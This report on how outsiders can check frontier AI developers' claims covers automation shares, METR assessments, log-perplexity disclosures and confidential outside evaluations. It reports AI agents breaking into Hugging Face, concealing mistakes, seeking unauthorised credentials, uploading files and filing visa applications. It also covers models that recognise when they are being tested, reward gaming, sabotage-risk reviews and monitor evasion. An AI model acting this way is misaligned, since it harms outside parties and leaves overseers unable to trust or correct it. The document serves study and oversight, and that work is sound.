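Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings. A model might overrate what another copy of itself achieved, or overlook guidance that a researcher gave in conversation. Using models doesn't make the figure wrong, though, and nobody could read the output of 30,000 agents by hand.

Claude's share also depends on whether it is measured by number of tasks or by hours of work. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take a person one hour, while staff lead 74 tasks that would each take ten. Claude's share is 26% by number of tasks but 26 ÷ (26 + 740) ≈ 3.4% by hours. To check the index, an outsider would need the list of tasks and their weights, the instructions and model version used for the ratings, and full logs for a random sample of tasks, so that people could rate them independently.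 Using one model to rate both the February and the August work would also help, because a change of rater could itself shift the result.

Even a perfectly measured share wouldn't show how much faster research was going. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has run into Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became ten times faster, the whole job would go 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

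On 6 September, OpenAI announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to intervene.

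OpenAI's claim is about what its system can do, while Anthropic's is about how much of the company's work Claude does, so the two can't be used to rank the companies. Checking OpenAI's claim would require the full set of tasks, including the failures, an account of how OpenAI chose them, the estimates of how long a person would have needed, and a record of each intervention. A system that succeeds on tasks its developers selected may do much worse on a laboratory's day-to-day work.

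### What METR could check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an outside check, though it measures the models' progress rather than the share of work they do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

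METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, progress would have sped up by a factor of only about 1.2 without AI, because a fifth of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. METR also warned that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative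 one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

*Iron Makes Iron*, written for Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports the objection that the November assessment lacks rigour, largely because Anthropic redacted so much of it. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80% figure.

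The other objection is that Anthropic's progress comes from spending on compute, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But steady growth in compute, however fast, should have kept progress at about its old pace, so the objection works only if that growth sped up. METR is confident that growth in training compute didn't speed up. A speed-up in compute for experiments is harder to rule out, because growth in Anthropic's total compute spending did speed up and its accounts don't show how much went to experiments.

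### When others heard about incidents

Internal use can also affect people outside the company. Three disclosures from 2026 show how long it took others to find out. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, from Scripps News and from MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

| What happened | When the company knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|
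| OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August |
| OpenAI models misbehaved in six separate cases, which included concealing mistakes, seeking unauthorised credentials and uploading files to the public internet | No dates given, but all six fell within the previous six months | OpenAI published the list in mid-September |
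| Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August | No date given | The New York Times had reported it by mid-October |

Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If a rule had required developers to report incidents within a set number of days of discovering them, the reporting period would have begun on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. How quickly the public learns of an incident therefore depends partly on how closely the developer monitors its agents.

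The visa applications took longer to become public. If the first dated from early May, the public didn't hear of it for more than five months, although the government may have known sooner. Jay Clayton, who heads the Trump administration's AI task force, said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations secure their systems.

OpenAI's list is the most informative of the three about internal use, because when a model fabricates a citation or conceals a mistake, there may be no outside victim to report it. OpenAI published its six cases voluntarily, along with a procedure for tracking and reporting similar ones, and no industry-wide standard required it to. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen, and a company that publishes none may not be looking for them. According to MeriTalk, Clayton's task force is considering mandatory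 incident reports and has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations.

### Whether a large capability gain could stay hidden

These incidents came to light within months. A harder question is whether a developer could make a large advance in capability and keep it secret for long enough to matter.

The METR assessment supports the view that some AI progress is already hidden from the public. Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He writes that with public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models rule this out.

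However, the public did have some information. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had already reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's newer models raised that figure to 1.9. Anthropic also invited METR in, and its warning to investors about accelerated progress came out a few days before the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks people inside the companies had been announcing this loudly and outsiders didn't believe them. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up.

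A company's public statements can still be firmer than its beliefs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. The public statement was defensible as a best guess, but it did not indicate how close the estimate was to 2.

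AI developers would find it difficult to conceal a major advance for long. They need investors and customers to pay for their chips, and both want to see good products. Hundreds of employees would also notice a sudden leap in capabilities, and employees do speak up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes a letter in which more than 1,300 staff of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research. The signatories believed the companies were close to fully automating that research.

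Automation could make it easier for a company to keep its AI research secret. If agents do most of the research, fewer people need to know about it, and the company can monitor the agents much more closely than it could employees. It could pay its bills by selling weaker models, and satellite images wouldn't reveal the research. An employee who warned the public would also need convincing proof, since the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

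The disagreement depends largely on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose the best internal model is four months ahead of the best public one. At the old pace, outsiders are missing four months of progress. At 1.9 times that pace, they would miss what used to be 4 × 1.9 = 7.6 months' worth, and at ten times the pace, more than three years' worth. The gap would grow this way even if developers kept their models secret no longer than they already do.

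Experts disagree about whether progress will ever go that fast. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that experts made different assumptions about how far AI research could be automated. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in that conclusion.

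### The reporting proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

One response is to require developers to report on automation before the disagreement is settled. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that the advocacy group ARI had proposed a framework to give the US government a clearer view of AI's role in developing new models. ARI had set out a detailed plan for such a reporting requirement in August.

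ARI's August plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), models its reporting requirements on securities law. Covered developers would file a confidential report with the federal government every quarter, like a 10-Q, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. The requirements would apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

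Each report would cover four broad categories of research work. For each category, the developer would report the share of compute that went to autonomous work and how many of the AI's outputs a person had examined. It would also report whether supervisors had the time, information and power to step in before those outputs were used in further research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

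ARI gives three reasons for treating this area separately. First, faster research could increase every other risk and outpace updates to safety standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so it makes sense to set up reporting early. Third, companies now hold the evidence that could settle the dispute over runaway progress, and they have reasons to keep it private.

Compute shares are a better basis for reporting than staff polls or a model's ratings of itself, because an auditor can check them against machine records. Someone would still have to define autonomous work. If a researcher glances at an agent's plan and clicks "approve", the company could count the next ten hours of computing as supervised. Rates of human review would help expose this only if reviewers recorded what they had read. ARI leaves such details to later rules.

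The public would see much less than the government. ARI would require public summaries only for safety, evaluation and oversight work, which it considers less commercially sensitive. The government would also publish aggregate reports. Only a handful of developers would be covered, so each could subtract its own figures from an aggregate and learn the combined total for its few rivals. Officials might have to keep the published figures vague to prevent this.

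Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for a truthful disclosure alone. That gives them less reason to delay disclosing bad news. A company might still worry that reporting rapid automation would lead to tighter reporting duties, which ARI's plan allows.

### Who uses which model for what

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it, but they still know little about where other organisations have deployed it. Anthropic publishes more on this than most developers. In January, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations from November 2025 by the skills involved, the difficulty of the task, how much autonomy Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. The ratings again came from the company's own model, since Anthropic produced them by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

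In an earlier report, Anthropic divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its population would suggest, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44% of business customers' API traffic and that nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated. Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic's own products. The Next Web attributes 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

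These figures measure how much organisations use Claude, not how much they depend on it. A hospital might use Claude for 2% of its work and be unable to admit patients without it, while a marketing firm might use it for half of its work and be able to switch to a competitor in an afternoon. To judge dependence, an outsider would need to know which organisations use the model, for which functions, what they would fall back on and how long a switch would take. The usage reports include none of this information.

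The January report is also incomplete because it draws only on Anthropic's own consumer app and API. It leaves out customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the source of nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Banks and government offices that already rent cloud computing may well buy Claude this way, so the report could be missing some of the most important customers.

Intermediaries also hide how many organisations depend on the same model. Suppose ten banks buy fraud detection from ten different software firms, seven of which use the same model. A regulator who looked at the banks' contracts would see ten suppliers. If the developer withdrew the model or an update made it worse, seven banks would have trouble on the same day. The banks and the developer might not have known that these seven banks relied on the same model.

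In *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August, ARI similarly argued that the United States relies increasingly on AI across its whole economy but hasn't formally recognised it as critical infrastructure. Unlike in sectors such as energy, the country therefore has no system for mapping where AI is used or for sharing information about failures.

Government purchasing has begun to require limited disclosure from AI suppliers. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, issued a contract clause in September that took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases of language models that handle government data. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that suppliers must notify the agency of incidents and changes to the model, and must plan for how the agency could stop using their product. A supplier that builds its product on someone else's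 model has the same duties, but may depend on the developer to tell it about changes. The clause doesn't apply to a contractor's internal systems if the government neither receives nor uses them, so a consultancy can use a model internally for its federal work without reporting it under this clause.

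## Capability figures that outsiders cannot reproduce

People who buy, regulate or depend on a model need to know what it can do, and most start from test scores that the developer measured and published itself. Such a score is good evidence only if someone else could run the same test and get roughly the same result.

### What a repeat test requires

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools used, the amount of computing allowed for each task, and the test questions. The outsider also needs a way to check whether those questions were in the model's training data.

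The tools and number of attempts a model is allowed can change the conclusion drawn from a test as well as the score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on a coding test called WeirdML V2, although progress on other measures sped up around the time developers moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One explanation it offers is that WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

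The amount of computing used per task also has a large effect on capability figures. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 30% of its attempts. With ten independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, it succeeds 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97% of the time, and a developer could truthfully publish either figure.

Leaving out a few questions matters less, but it can still change the order of models with close scores. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it tested them at high reasoning effort on a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved 70% of the 477 could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

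Training data is the hardest item to check. If a model can correctly answer 50% of questions it was not trained on, but has memorised 20 of a test's 100 questions, it will score about 60%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company in that year's transparency index to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. Outsiders could not rule out that the other twelve companies' models had been trained on test questions.

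A 2026 system card usually names the model and the tests, and gives the scores and some of the settings. It seldom includes everything needed to repeat the tests, and readers mostly have to take the developer's word about training data. Anthropic's recent cards, for example, include an automated misalignment score, which measures how often a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. To reproduce those numbers, a reader would need the test scenarios and the grading method.

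The models also make such scores harder to trust. METR's *Notes* describes a November experiment covering 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake.

Independent testing solves part of the problem. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs every model with consistent prompts, settings and marking criteria, so its scores are easier to compare than the developers' own. But the scores still don't show how useful the answers will be to customers. In March, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Naam makes a similar complaint about benchmark-based forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that internal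 data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. He adds that Anthropic has not released data of the same quality.

### Late and missing documents

For some releases in 2025, readers had no card to examine. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its main model. During a delay, customers use the model with only the launch announcement to rely on.

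Since then, publication has become less voluntary. METR's January 2026 guide for laboratory staff summarises California, EU, New York and Illinois rules for frontier developers. But a card published on time can still omit the settings used to produce a score.

The larger change came at the end of 2026, when companies began to publish a measurement they had long kept out of even their most detailed model cards.

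### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. He argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

The measure is log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. A model reads text that its developer kept out of training, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on through T tokens, then

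log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

Perplexity is e raised to this power. ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity*, a glossary entry, uses the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens in a snippet of code. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. Dividing by three gives a log-perplexity of 0.77, or a perplexity of about 2.15. With base-2 logarithms, the log-perplexity would be 1.11 bits, so a figure reported without its unit can mislead.

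OpenAI's figures are assumed to be in nats. The third column converts each one into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
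| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The steps in the third column look small next to the abilities in the fourth. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be. According to The Free Press Journal, he concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

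The link between the score and the mathematical results is also weaker than the table suggests. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account, but points out in thezvi that many other things about the models were improving at the same time. The results came with a model that scored 0.76, but this doesn't show that the lower score caused them.

Pachocki also proposed shared limits on development, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that no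 other developer was described as agreeing to the plan when OpenAI announced it.

### METR's analysis of the acceleration

Two days later, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots log-perplexity against release date for the 13 models and fits two straight lines that meet at a break point. Until February 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed four and a half years to lower log-perplexity by 0.1 at the old rate, but would need less than eight months at the new one.

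Cotra and Denain call this "a very striking acceleration". They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on it. But that line covers less than a year and is therefore based on few models.

The earlier line covers a period of uneven decline. OpenAI's score fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and thezvi notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had scarcely improved on it. Nearly all of the decline before 2026 therefore came at the start. The sevenfold figure compares 2026 with a period when the score mostly stood still, and the pace of 2026 looks less unusual next to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

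How worrying the acceleration is depends on its cause. If AI systems are now improving the training of their successors, the pace could keep rising. But according to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the change, in a footnote to his post, mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, though he adds that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

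In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks METR should have included a similar explanation based on public information. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The five or six months between the resulting model and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually put at three to four months. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, but doesn't claim that it is certainly right.

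Reporting from before the jump fits this account. In October 2025, Transformer described the pause in pretraining growth as temporary and partly due to a shortage of chips. By Josh You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. A company in that position would probably catch up quickly once it had more chips.

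OpenAI's curve alone can't show how much AI contributed to the fall in loss. An outsider would need each model's training compute and the date its pretraining finished, since release dates also reflect months of testing and commercial timing. With the compute figures, an analyst could use the usual relation between loss and compute to work out how much of the fall came from larger runs. The rest would be due to better methods and data, and outsiders could judge AI's contribution to those only if OpenAI supplied records of who or what designed them.

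### Whether the score measures the right thing

OpenAI calculated its figures on a fixed snapshot of its own internal code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Because the code is private, a model is less likely to have seen it in training, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without OpenAI's permission. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. A developer could improve its score by training on more code without making the model better at anything else.

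thezvi reports two doubts about the shape of the curve. Toby Ord, a researcher who writes about AI and compute, suspects that it may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits that the test set is small. The other doubt concerns the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In the example above, the model gave the whole snippet a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, which is a total loss of 2.30 nats. Divided by three tokens, that gives a log-perplexity of 0.77. If another tokeniser cut the same snippet into two longer tokens, and the model predicted the code equally well, the same total would be divided by two and the log-perplexity would rise to 1.15. If OpenAI didn't correct for its change of tokeniser, some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4 might not be real.

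Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, because part of any text is unpredictable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that progress will appear to slow near this floor, even though each small gain will then mean a larger leap in ability. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would represent about a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.3, but nearly half if it were 0.6.

The most serious limitation of log-perplexity is that it measures only pretraining, so it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. IT之家 reports his comparison of OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's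 capabilities index, on which higher is better.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in log-perplexity and by 22 points on the index. A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

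Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure if a limit depends on it. They could stop pretraining just short of the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. He would rely on measures including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

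Pachocki had already listed as a weakness that the measure leaves out later training, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are therefore strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI did not propose one. Log-perplexity is still useful for showing whether pretraining itself has sped up, because a test of the finished model can't separate that from the effects of later training.

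### What Microsoft's score shows

Soon afterwards, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, in the same range as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in thezvi). Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text, and its model uses the same tokeniser, so Suleyman described the numbers as directly comparable.

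Microsoft's result shows that two companies can compare base models without sharing their weights or training methods. It doesn't show that MAI-2 is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol after both have had later training. The test may also have favoured OpenAI, because its models could have learned the company's programming habits from other parts of its code. Outsiders have to rely on the two companies' statements for both numbers.

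Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test text a special case. He suggested that other developers report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. If the snippet in the example is 12 bytes long, the model's error is 3.32 bits ÷ 12 ≈ 0.28 bits per byte, whether the tokeniser cuts it into two tokens or three.

This corrects for different tokenisers, but developers would still need a common text. A public text could end up in training data, by accident or otherwise, and a private one would need an owner whom every developer trusts. Until they agree on a text, comparisons between most companies will remain rough. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan cautioned that readers can compare the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their heights, because each company used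 its own data and units.

### Publishing despite the competitive cost

Pachocki wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. OpenAI therefore accepted that secrecy had commercial value, but gave up some of that secrecy without being legally required to.

Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi, concluded that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive and that Anthropic should publish its own. His conclusion may be hasty. Rivals can learn from a loss figure how far OpenAI has got, but not what data, methods or compute it used. The curve also made OpenAI look strong because its models were improving rapidly, and a company whose curve had flattened would lose more by publishing it.

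Mowshowitz thought securities law might stop Anthropic from replying before 14 December, when its quiet period after the share sale ended. Investors might also ask why the figures weren't in the S-1. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December, so the law evidently did not prevent it.

凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, on Anthropic's capability index. On the same day, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. That would put most of them below California's threshold, but he gave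 no figure for any particular model.

OpenAI published its figures in late November, about nine months after METR's break point in February. Outsiders could test the models released in between and see that they were improving, but they couldn't tell that pretraining had sped up. OpenAI had been tracking the measure, log-perplexity, all along. If developers had already agreed to a limit based on it, outsiders would have needed each new model's score before the company used the model.

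## Outside evaluators bound by confidentiality

A company that won't publish its test scores, logs or compute figures may still show them to an outside evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. The evaluator studies the material and publishes a conclusion, so the public learns whether a competent outsider believed the company without rivals learning much. But readers never see the evidence, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement and on its freedom to report what it found. That freedom depends largely on the evaluator's contract with the company.

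### What the contract settles

An evaluator's access limits which questions it can answer. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't show how staff use a model inside the company, or whether the company's monitoring covers every use. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to be embedded, meaning they work inside the developer with the same access as employees.

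The developer normally chooses the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran on models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any involvement from the companies, which publish their weights. But an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see the training records of a closed model. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that this control over access gives developers leverage over what evaluators report.

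Payment could give AI companies more leverage over evaluators, but METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, only access and free use of the models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026. Not taking payment from the companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still can't do this work without their cooperation.

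Some contracts give the company a right to approve the evaluator's text before publication. METR (2026) states in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. A right of approval can distort the public record even if the company never edits the text. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those three. The public then sees eight reviews, one of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. If evaluators may announce each review when they start it, readers can at least count those that were never published.

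A right to redact is narrower, since it lets the company remove passages but leaves the conclusion in place. Readers lose less when the evaluator may describe what is missing. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

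METR had better terms earlier that year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR explains that each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control. METR could also state that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

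### The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR's review of an Anthropic report from early 2026 describes one such exchange in detail. In the report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report on 11 February, including the passages it planned to withhold from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions.

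METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges the redactions by four criteria:

- Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests reasonably against society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether a hidden passage bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

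Materiality probably matters most to readers of the public version, because even a justified redaction can remove the one fact on which the argument depends.

Anthropic made five redactions. It labelled four as intellectual property protection, which METR broadly accepted, and the fifth as public safety, where METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security". METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

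METR also reported that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. However, the four criteria covered only passages cut from the report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared with METR only in private correspondence.

One of METR's doubts came from that correspondence. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar in training and capabilities to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and the changes in scale and training were unlikely to have made it behave dramatically differently. METR asked about those changes, and Anthropic described them privately. From these answers and its own measurements of the models' abilities, METR concluded that the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's behaviour gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

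METR rated this a minor issue and still agreed that a model trained in this way was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals. Readers can't judge whether that rating is right. The older model would be a fairly good guide to the newer one if training compute had risen by half, but a poor guide if it had risen tenfold, and the public text doesn't show which is closer to the truth. During Anthropic's review of the text before publication, METR reworded one minor issue, almost certainly this one, to reveal less about the changes in scale and training. METR said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

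Private answers also led METR to withdraw or soften some objections. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. METR published this and added that it now thought other experiments in the report were slightly more likely to have undetected problems.

Some of METR's most useful criticism required no confidential information. Anthropic had written that none of 16 surveyed employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The model's system card showed that five of them had originally thought this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. Anyone could have compared the two documents, but few people outside an evaluation team would read both closely enough to notice the discrepancy.

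METR's overall agreement with Anthropic also rested partly on public evidence. METR said it would have been less confident if customers hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, a record that doesn't exist when an evaluator reviews a model before release.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared.

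### The 2025 pilot and the compute estimate

METR had used the same four criteria in its first review of this kind, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes redactions of information about how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, and how the models differed between generations. METR judged the redactions reasonable and found that only those covering how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between successive models were material to its assessment.

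Part of that evidence was an estimate of how much effective compute had increased. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic mentioned in the public report that it had shared the estimate, but it didn't publish the number. METR agreed with the decision not to publish it and acknowledged that it couldn't directly verify the estimate.

An effective compute figure is hard to check because it combines two quantities. Suppose a developer trains a new model with three times as many operations as the last one, using better methods that get the same result from half the compute. Effective compute has then risen sixfold (3 × 2). An evaluator needs machine records from both training runs to confirm the threefold increase in operations, and the developer's experiments comparing the old and new methods to confirm the twofold gain. Anthropic gave METR a little information about its method at first and later explained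 how it estimated the gain from better methods.

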